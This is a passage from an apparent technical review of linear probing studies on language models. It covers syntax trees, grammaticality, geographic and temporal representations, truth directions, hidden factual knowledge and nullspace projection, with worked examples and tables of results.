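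They then predicted each relation's score from the distance between its words and the diversity of its heads. For diversity they used an entropy that takes similarity into account,

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σᵧ Z(x, y) p(y)

where p(x) is how often word x is the head and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. Two equally common heads give 1 bit if they are unrelated, 0.42 bits if their similarity is 0.5, and 0 bits if they are identical. For BERT-base the fitted equation was

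score = 1.045 − 0.082 H − 0.252 m + 0.163 s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the distance in words. If a relation has a head diversity of 2 bits and always joins adjacent words, the equation predicts that the probe will recover 88 percent of its links. At a constant distance of four words, the prediction falls to 53 percent.

These three quantities accounted for 73.6 percent of the variance between relations in BERT-base and 61 to 75 percent in four other models. Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diversity as a limit on the models' abstraction, since an abstract representation of "object" should work equally well for all verbs. This is plausible, but the limit could also be in the probe, because a single matrix may fit a varied set of heads less well. The analysis is correlational, covers 42 relations, and uses only one trained probe per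 layer.

As a control, they repeated the analysis on a RoBERTa model pretrained on sentences with shuffled words. The probe found only 9.3 percent of the links, and distance no longer predicted which links it found, so the distance effect does not come from the trees or the scoring. However, 9.3 percent is far below the 26.8 percent that Hewitt and Manning obtained from word vectors without context, so missing word order may not be the only reason for the low score.

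Larger models did not clearly do better. The probe recovered 81.5 percent of the links from BERT-base and 78.3 percent from GPT-J-6B, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. That comparison favours BERT, because GPT-J processes text only from left to right. The smallest version of GPT-2 also works from left to right, and it scored 77.6 percent, less than one point below GPT-J, which is roughly 50 times its size. Two models can't establish a trend, but they show that structural-probe scores need not rise much with size.

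### The order of the layers

The structural probe worked best on BERT's middle layers. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) asked whether different linguistic properties become decodable at different depths. They trained each probe on a weighted sum of all the layers and examined the learned weights. They also gave the probe one more layer at a time and recorded how much each addition improved the score.

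Both measurements placed part of speech first, then syntactic relations and named entities, with coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) late. The paper's title refers to the similar sequence of steps in older language-processing software. This order holds only on average. In individual sentences, BERT sometimes identified a word's part of speech after it had identified who did what to whom.

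Later work supports the rough order but not a strict separation of tasks by layer. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar sequence in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, but the learned weights had several peaks, and part-of-speech information remained in the middle layers. It therefore advises against using only the best layer. The conditional-probing results for RoBERTa are consistent with these findings.

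The order may also partly reflect how far apart the relevant words are, rather than how abstract the property is. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers were better at recovering links between distant words. Coreference often spans long distances, while a word's part of speech can usually be determined from its neighbours.

*What do you learn from context?* (2019) also found that hidden states from four models outperformed context-free word vectors by a much wider margin on syntactic tasks than on semantic ones. Middle-to-late layers still do well in newer studies of syntax. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) trained probes to recognise phrases like "day to day", and probes on layer 9 were best at rejecting versions with scrambled word order.

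### Grammaticality in 25 models

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in general. They probed 25 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Llama 3, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They left out chat models, whose later training might include explicit discussion of grammar.

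They used difference-in-means probes on the last layer, usually at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. They centred the hidden states on their mean before fitting, so a sentence counted as grammatical if θ·h was above 0. They fitted each probe 100 times, each time on a different random sample of 1,600 sentences. They also fitted "null" probes in the same way but with shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if its accuracy was significantly above that of the null probes and at least 5 percentage points higher on average.

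In the first experiment, the training sentences came from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, and the test sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 datasets of minimal pairs. Each dataset covers one type of error, such as "The cats licked itself" instead of "themselves". The probe succeeded on 9 of the 67 datasets for Pythia-14M and on 63 for Qwen3-14B. It succeeded on at least 27 for every model except Pythia-14M.

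A probe can count as successful with 56 percent accuracy, only slightly above the roughly 50 percent that null probes score. Even for the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes averaged only 66.6 percent accuracy in English. The rise from 13.4 to 94.0 percent therefore means that a small signal became detectable for many more types of error, not that the probe on Qwen3-14B classified 94 percent of sentences correctly.

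The second experiment used 40 datasets in which annotators had marked the word where the error becomes certain, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim fitted separate probes at the marked word, at the token before it ("dogs") and at the end of the sentence. In all 25 models, they found a signal at the marked word and at the end, but none at the token before. In many pairs, the text before the marked word is the same in both versions, so a left-to-right model produces identical hidden states and the probe has no signal to find. This control is therefore mainly useful for measuring noise. Accuracy there differed from the null by between −2.6 and +1.7 points, which is why Li and Kim set the threshold for success at 5 points.

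Li and Kim trained a probe on each of the 40 datasets and tested it on all the others to check for a general signal. Excluding pairs about the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by only 4.1 points at the marked word and 2.2 points at the end. Accuracy was still higher when the training and test datasets covered the same phenomenon, by 14.0 and 6.6 points, so part of each probe's direction is specific to one kind of error. Similarities in sentence length, words and hidden states explained some of the differences in accuracy, but accuracy remained well above the null after they removed these effects statistically.

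Model size accounted for 59.0 percent of the variation between models in success at the end of the sentence. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the highest success rate, 94.4 percent, ahead of larger models. Li and Kim always used the last layer, so some of the trend could come from differences between models in how much grammatical information is still decodable there. Shuffled labels also do not control for the larger models' greater width.

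How well probes transferred from English to other languages depended on the model. Li and Kim trained probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. These probes did only slightly worse than probes trained on the test language for the two Llama models they tried, but much worse for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

### Probability and acceptability

Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so a probe for grammaticality might only detect low probability. To test this, Li and Kim reversed the usual relationship in the training data, taking the grammatical sentences from the least probable 20 percent and the ungrammatical ones from the most probable 20 percent. A probe that relied on probability would learn that improbable sentences are grammatical, and would then do badly on normal test data. But the largest average drop in accuracy for any model was 3.2 points,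 and only the smallest models lost a noticeable share of their successful probes.

Grammaticality is harder to distinguish from acceptability, meaning how natural a sentence sounds to people. Acceptability also depends on whether the sentence is plausible or easy to imagine. Li and Kim assembled 26 datasets on such properties, including plausibility, factual truth and emotional arousal. Grammar probes succeeded on 11.2 percent of these datasets on average, and probes trained on these properties succeeded on 11.5 percent of the grammar datasets. Probes trained on one grammar dataset succeeded on 55.9 percent of the other grammar datasets. The directions for grammar and acceptability therefore only partly overlap.

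To find out whether the overlap carried the grammar signal, they removed it. If θ is the grammar direction and φ the direction for another property,

θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

has no component along φ. For φ they used either the average direction of all 26 datasets or the single direction most similar to θ. The probes did about as well as before. When φ was instead an average of directions from other grammar datasets, the probes could no longer detect errors, so the method does remove a signal when the right direction is taken out. This is good evidence that the probes do not depend on the acceptability directions Li and Kim measured, although other aspects of acceptability might lie along directions they did not try.

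Plausibility had a similarly small effect. Probes trained on plausible sentences lost 1.1 points of accuracy on average when the test sentences were nonsensical, and 90.2 percent of the successful probes still succeeded.

### A second study with artificial errors

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, published two months earlier, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. Its researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made a corrupted copy of most of them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Some of the corrupted sentences are still grammatical, and a language model rated about 6 percent of a sample acceptable. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on the hidden states of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, chose the best layer using held-out artificial data, and tested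 the probe on benchmarks of real linguistic errors.

The table gives AUROC for the probe and for the model's average log-probability per token, as 95 percent intervals, on three English benchmarks.

| Model | Score | BLiMP | CoLA | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Probe | 0.73–0.74 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.66–0.70 |
| | Probability | 0.61 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.50–0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probe | 0.76 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.61–0.66 |
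| | Probability | 0.60–0.61 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 0.77 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.59–0.64 |
| | Probability | 0.58 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.49–0.54 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Probe | 0.79 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.71 |
| | Probability | 0.58 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.49–0.54 |

The probe beat probability in every case, but it was trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples, while the probability comparison needed none. Sent pairs that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", are a better test of what the probe responds to. On those pairs, probability did better than the probe.

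Size made much less difference in this study than in Li and Kim's experiments. The larger Llama model's AUROC was 2 or 3 points higher than the smaller one's on BLiMP and CoLA but lower on SyntaxGym. The two Gemma models had the same score on CoLA. These results are compatible with Li and Kim's because their smallest model had 14 million parameters, while the smallest here had 1 billion. The study also used the best layer for each model, which removes one possible source of a size trend.

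The probe's scores correlated only weakly with log-probability on BLiMP, at 0.23 to 0.31. A ridge regression on the same hidden states predicted average log-probability with an R-squared of 0.51 to 0.73. The hidden states therefore contain information about both grammaticality and probability, in different directions.

### Can probability show grammatical knowledge?

Before these studies, most evidence about grammar in language models came from comparing the probabilities of two sentences. The linguist Roni Katzir objected in 2023 that a model trained to predict text does not distinguish grammaticality from likelihood, and gave cases where a model assigned a higher probability to an ungrammatical continuation than to a grammatical one. People do distinguish the two. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" contains a common mistake, yet it is probably more probable than many long, correct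 sentences about unusual events.

Defenders of the method accept that probability also depends on length, word frequency and meaning, so they use minimal pairs, where a difference in probability mostly reflects grammar. Critics such as Evelina Leivada and her colleagues reply that people can judge a sentence on its own, and that a model should have to do the same. Results in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality* support both sides. Gemma-2-9B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 75 percent of BLiMP pairs, but probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC of only 0.58 when sentences from the same benchmark were unpaired.

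Probes can give a single sentence a grammaticality score that researchers can separate from its probability. A probe on Gemma-2-9B reached 88 percent on the pairs and an AUROC of 0.79 on unpaired sentences. These results suggest that likelihood is not the only grammar-related property that probes can decode from a model's hidden states. A poor result from probability alone therefore does not show that the model lacks grammatical information.

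However, neither measure is better for every kind of grammar. In all six models of that study, probability was 6 to 16 points more accurate on pairs about ellipsis (leaving out repeated words), and the probe was 12 to 23 points more accurate on words such as "ever" that need a negative context. Li and Kim also found datasets on which one method was more accurate in nearly all their models. On pairs, their probes ranged from 13.4 points worse than probability to 6.9 points better, and they tended to beat probability in the larger models.

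Li and Kim regard the question of whether language models can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones as settled. Their results show that the distinction can be decoded, at least weakly, across many kinds of error. Katzir's objection is about what a model knows, and the probe provides less direct evidence of that. The researchers supplied the labels used to find the direction. Accuracy on single sentences was about 67 percent, which is far from a firm boundary between good and bad sentences. Neither study tested whether changing the hidden states along that direction changes what the model writes.

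## What probes have found about places, dates, truth and unspoken answers

Unlike most grammar, a city's latitude cannot be worked out from the text without some knowledge of geography. If a probe trained on other cities predicts the latitude from the hidden state of the city's name, the model must have learned something in pretraining that helps to place the city. That could be a map, a list of which cities belong to which country, or just a tendency for names from similar texts to get similar hidden states.

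### Coordinates and dates in Llama 2

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, people and artworks, as well as news headlines, through Llama 2 models. They used ridge regression to predict coordinates or a date from the hidden state at the last token of each name. The dates were years of death for historical figures, release dates for songs, films and books, and publication dates for headlines from 2010 to 2020. They kept all works by one creator on the same side of the split, so that a probe could not predict a song's date from its singer.

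The table gives R-squared on unseen names, with the linear probe first and a small neural network second. All the probes read a layer 60 percent of the way through the model.

| Dataset | Names | Llama 2, 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.911 / 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.864 / 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 / 0.204 | 0.237 / 0.230 | 0.359 / 0.312 |
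| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 / 0.775 | 0.804 / 0.818 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 / 0.746 | 0.806 / 0.808 | 0.885 / 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 / 0.467 | 0.645 / 0.656 | 0.746 / 0.739 |

The linear probe's score rises with model size in every row. The neural network never scores more than 0.02 higher and sometimes scores much lower, so a weighted sum can recover whatever the hidden states contain about position and date. The probes do worst on New York, probably because most of its schools, bridges and housing blocks rarely appear in text.

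Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores again rose with size but stayed well below those of Llama 2. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on Pythia-2.8B and got 0.74 for coordinates and 0.70 for years of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that much of the difference comes from the amount of pretraining text, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Comparing models from different families is therefore a poor way to measure the effect of size.

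### A map or a list of countries?

A high R-squared does not require a map, as Gurnee and Tegmark themselves pointed out. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, so that x_c is 1 for places in country c and 0 for all others. A linear probe can then predict

latitude = Σ_c L_c x_c

where L_c is the average latitude of the training places in country c. Every place lands at the centre of its country. The model contains only a list of countries, and the probe has learned the geography from its labels. Barenholtz calculated how well such a predictor would do if it always had the right country. Its R-squared is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the world probes above.

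To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. They measured each place's *proximity error*, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. It rose from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance, when a New York borough was left out. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed it (0.115 to 0.119).

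The probe tended to put countries missing from its training data in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong absolute position. If the model had represented only which country each place was in, the probe would have had no basis for placing a country it had never seen. Gurnee and Tegmark still call the result weak evidence for a learned map, because the model might also have features for larger regions, such as Scandinavia. The result for centuries is similarly weak evidence because the centuries on either side stay in the training data.

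Barenholtz made the gaps larger. With a whole continent missing from the training data, R-squared for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average position every time. With a fifth of the historical figures missing, grouped by year of death, R-squared fell from 0.78 to 0.19. Most of that drop came from the ends of the timeline. The median error was about 100 years for the two periods between 1386 and 1814, but 509 years for the earliest period.

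These tests challenge the list-of-countries account, but a model could fail them even if that account is wrong. A probe trained without places in the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range. If the model stored positions as points on a globe, longitude would not be a linear function of those points, and a linear probe would fail even if the model's map were perfect.

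### Can word co-occurrence produce the map?

Texts about neighbouring places mention the same languages, weather and institutions, and texts about contemporaries mention the same events. A model trained to predict words could therefore give neighbouring places, or people who lived at the same time, similar hidden states without representing space or time as such. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) found that language models of the time encoded little more geography than Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it. Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier work covered few cities and no model above 345 million parameters.

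Barenholtz tested fixed word vectors on the names that Gurnee and Tegmark used. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name predicted coordinates with an R-squared of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R-squared of 0.42 to 0.57. A name can be ambiguous, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

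| Representation | Coordinates, R-squared (latitude / longitude) | Median error, km | Year of death, R-squared | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R-squared on coordinates, but their typical error is twice as large. R-squared depends heavily on the largest errors, so equal values can hide a big difference in precision. Barenholtz acknowledges that the article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because they come with the right person or place already identified and the datasets are also drawn from Wikipedia.

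Barenholtz argues that the language models' lead over word vectors comes mostly from choosing the right country or century. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2-7B, though this was still higher than GloVe's 0.06. But an ordinary probe mainly fits the large differences between countries, which can hide smaller differences within them. When Barenholtz subtracted what country membership predicts and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Subtracting what the word vectors predict as well lowered the correlations to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B's hidden states therefore contain information about position within a country beyond what country labels and these word vectors predict.

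The co-occurrence objection weakens the inference from a high R-squared to a map, because simple word statistics already produce much of that R-squared. It does not show that the models have no map, and Barenholtz does not claim that it does.

### Geography in small and large models

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the world-places experiment to many more models, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and several relatives of BERT. They put each name in the question "Where is X in the world?" and probed its last token. R-squared rose with model size across architectures, and the probes produced recognisable maps even for tiny models. But BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as Pythia-1B, and the multilingual XLM-R did worse than other models of its size.

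Larger models have wider hidden states, and the extra width alone could improve a probe's scores. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each hidden state to a copy of itself, and scores fell slightly. But a copy gives a linear probe no new combinations to fit, so this test could hardly have found an advantage. Barenholtz ran a more informative test, reducing every hidden state to its 300 main directions of variation. This lowered R-squared by only 0.01 or 0.02 for both Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, so width explains little of the gap between them.

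Godey and colleagues also found that errors became more uneven across countries as models grew. They used the Gini coefficient,

G = Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (N Σᵢ xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the average squared error for country i and N is the number of countries. This measures relative inequality. If two countries' errors fall from 10 and 20 to 4 and 12, G rises from 0.33 to 0.5, although both countries are better off. Something similar happened here, since accuracy improved on every continent. In the Pythia models, errors tended to be smaller for countries whose names appeared more often in the pretraining text, although the correlation was mild.

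The best layer to probe may depend on the prompt. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe scores levelled off about halfway through the network, whereas *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that later layers gave the most precise estimates of location. That work used a nonlinear probe and prompts that asked the model for coordinates, so the later layers may have been computing the answer.

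### Above, below, left and right

Probing for spatial relations between objects raises a different problem, because the prompt often states the relation. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, wrote sentences such as "The cup is above the table" using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model identified the relation almost perfectly. Matching each sentence against a list of six phrases would also identify the relation, so this score is no evidence that the model represents space internally.

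In a model of space, "left" should point the opposite way from "right", and "above and left" should be roughly the sum of its parts. At layer 24, "left" and "right" were almost exactly opposite (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but "above" and "below" scored 0.45 and "in front" and "behind" 0.11. When Tehenan and colleagues kept only the directions along which the relations differ most, all three pairs scored above 0.97, and the average cosine similarity between combined relations and the sums of their parts rose from 0.40 to 0.99. However, discarding the other directions makes near-perfect opposites much easier to obtain.

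Scores are far lower when the model has to work out a layout. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports a peak R-squared of 0.37 to 0.40 for tasks that involve combining relations or following spatial instructions. The features for different kinds of task overlapped less than one would expect if the model used a single internal map.

### A direction for truth

A truth probe is trained to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark built datasets of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, and which of two numbers is larger ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They added negated versions and statements joined by "and" or "or". They mainly tested whether a probe trained on one dataset would work on another.

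Negation shows how a probe can fail. Suppose a model has a width of 2, with truth in the first entry and the strength of association between the two names in the second:

| Statement | Hidden state | Score from a probe trained on the first two rows |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 10 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −2) | −6 |
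| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 |

The difference-in-means direction from the first two rows is (2, 4). It gets both negated statements wrong because it relies mostly on association. Training on all four rows gives (2, 0), which classifies every statement correctly. Marks and Tegmark likewise found that, in practice, training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets.

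Researchers compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the 7-billion model, the hidden states for number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion model, both kinds separated along a common direction. Probes also transferred better in the two larger models, where those trained only on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified more than 95 percent of statements about Spanish translations. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but later studies have tested many more sizes, measuring both truth judgements and how well models distinguish facts they can recall from those they can't.

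Probability does not explain these results. Among negated translations, true statements were usually the less probable ones (a correlation of −0.89). Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets like this. Marks and Tegmark could not separate truth from being commonly believed, however, because they used only uncontroversial statements. (They also shifted hidden states along the truth direction to change the model's verdicts.)

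In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why predicting text might produce such a direction. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, a model can predict the next one better by tracking whether the text so far has been true. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this property. It memorised individual facts quickly and learned to separate true from false only much later. In real text, this signal might reflect the reliability of a source as much as the truth of a particular statement.

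### Does one direction serve every topic?

Whether probes find a general truth direction depends on the layer and on how hard a statement is to check. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements about cities were nearly perfect on those statements from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every pair of true and false statements the wrong way round, as in the example above. In the middle layers, probes trained on the city statements worked on both kinds. Someone who probed only a single early layer would have concluded that the model has no general truth direction.

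Probes failed on harder statements, and choosing a better layer did not fix this. One dataset required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these longer lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Truth was still decodable, but along a different direction. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities (0.96) but poorly to sums with two or three operations.

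Asking the model whether the statement was correct also changed the direction and helped probes trained on arithmetic transfer to simple facts. Poulis and colleagues note that their harder statements are also longer, so length may partly explain the failures.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, rather than whether a given statement is true. These probes transferred between three sets of factual questions but generally failed on other tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe, but its test sets a low threshold for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. Overall, the evidence supports a shared direction for simple facts that a model can recall, at least in the middle and later layers of models with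 several billion parameters, but not a single direction for everything that is true.

### Hidden factual knowledge

If hidden states separate true from false, a probe might pick out a correct answer that the model does not give. Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They compared scoring methods by K, the share of a question's correct-incorrect answer pairs in which a method scores the correct answer higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its hidden states has a clearly higher K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

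One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is easy to get wrong because BMW has an engine called the B58. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the candidates by Gemma 2 9B's probability of writing them put the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each candidate was correct and ranking them by the probability of "True" did so in five pairs, and a linear probe did so in all eight.

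In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than the best output-based method's. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, mainly because asking Llama whether an answer was correct worked well.

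In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Excluding questions where the model had produced the answer in different words lowered the figure to 7.2 percent. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Adding the missing correct answers to the samples would have raised it to 32.0 percent.

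The comparison is not entirely even, because the probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions while the output-based methods used no labels. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added also came from a database, so they might differ in style from names the model sampled. An input-only baseline would show how much these differences matter.

### Correct values behind wrong answers

A probe can also recover an answer that appears in the prompt but that the model fails to give. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B a prompt that assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with 256 tokens of filler after each, and then asked for KEY1. The model was right 20 percent of the time. When it chose a wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right one 74 percent of the time. Chance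 is about 2 percent. A probe on the looked-up vector of the final token, which is the same in every prompt, scored 1.9 percent, so the last-layer probe did not succeed just because the model kept missing the same few words.

With 512 tokens of filler, the model got every trial wrong and the probe's accuracy fell to 39 percent. These results show that the right word had reached the position where the model answers, but the model still gave a different one. They don't test stored facts, because the prompt states the answer.

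In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can report changes to their own hidden states. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a large vector to the hidden states of one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also used a linear probe at the final token to identify the altered sentence. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe was 98.3 percent accurate, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1 percent. In the finished base model, the probe was 99.1 percent accurate and the model's answers were 89.6 percent accurate.

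The early gap is less striking because a model at that stage may be unable to answer any question of this kind. The added vector was also four times as long as a typical hidden state. Before pretraining, when the model's weights were random, the probe was already 37.2 percent accurate, compared with 11.3 percent for shuffled labels. A large disturbance leaves a trace in later computation whether or not the model has been trained. Rubin and colleagues conclude that reporting where the vector was added may require much less than a general ability to inspect one's own computation.

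The model's accuracy also varied greatly with the setup. It fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent when the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, so one poor result would not show that the model cannot report the change.

### Did the model form the answer?

A probe trained on correct answers may construct an answer that the model never formed, just as a probe can learn countries' locations from its training labels when the hidden states encode only which country is named. Suppose the hidden state for a question about someone's spouse encodes only whether the suggested name fits the person's country and century. A probe could learn from other couples that a good fit usually means a correct answer. It would then rank the true spouse above most alternatives, even though nothing in the model connects the two people.

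*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) treats a model as having the relevant knowledge whenever a probe picks the right option, which rules out the possibility that the probe succeeds when the model lacks that knowledge. These probes were more accurate than the models' own answers. A second set of probes predicted which option the model would choose, often with more than 90 percent accuracy. The two sets' predictions do differ, but only the second set's are directly tied to the model's behavior.

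If a model's output probabilities already favour the right answer, a probe cannot have invented it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent, yet a linear probe tested on new logical structures had an AUROC of 0.964. A measure of word overlap reached 0.759 and a separate text encoder 0.642, so the wording explains only part of the probe's success.

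They then compared the scores that the model gave to "yes" and "no" before answering. The "yes" score minus the "no" score had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. This difference was higher for valid conclusions but always positive, so the model never said "no". Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe had an AUROC of 0.989, and the difference between the model's own scores had one of 0.980. Most of the apparently hidden information had therefore reached the output.

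Villuri and colleagues apply this diagnosis to earlier claims of hidden knowledge in general. It fits studies that compare a probe with the answers a model writes, but it fits Gekhman and colleagues' result less well, because K compares answers to the same question, and moving a cut-off does not change their order. Villuri and colleagues also warn about studies where the model writes its answers freely, because ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did.

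The probe had a clearer advantage on another task, in which the model read directions for a short walk on a grid and judged whether a stated end point was correct. The probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own scores. The probe could not have relied on the end points alone, since every false one was the true end of another walk. That leaves two explanations. The model may have partly worked out the answer without using it in its scores, or the probe may have combined pieces of the route that the model never put together.

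*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) proposes a test for facts that needs no probe. The test gives the model the first token of the correct answer and lets it write the rest. The control uses the first tokens of wrong answers of the same type that were equally probable beforehand. If the model completes the correct name after the right cue, the rest of the answer must have come from the model, although a short or easily guessed name is weaker evidence.

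## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

To test whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode, researchers change the hidden states and observe what happens to the output. They can remove the property or replace its value with another.

### Encoding what the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that networks encode properties that do not help with their training task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. The other version had the same number of examples, but the tenses varied.

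They then froze the networks and probed them for tense. For a network that averages the hidden states of an LSTM, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate after past-tense training and 82.9 percent accurate after mixed training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two accuracies were also similar when the probe tested whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8 and 79.5 percent).

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to between 61 and 64 percent but stayed about the same for both kinds of training data. In another experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in networks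 with fewer hidden units.

Predicting text is different, because tracking tense probably helps. These experiments show that a probe's score cannot establish that a language model uses tense, but they don't show that language models ignore it.

### Nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), originally to remove gender bias from word vectors. Each round trains a linear probe with weights w and subtracts from every hidden state its component along w:

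h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The score of the new state is w·h′ = w·h − (w·h / ‖w‖²)‖w‖² = 0, so the probe can no longer distinguish between the new states. They all lie in the *nullspace* of w, the set of vectors whose score is zero.

The four hidden states from the earlier worked example show one round. Logistic regression separated them with w = (1, 1), so ‖w‖² = 2:

| Class | h | w·h | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
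| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 1 | (3, 2) | 5 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
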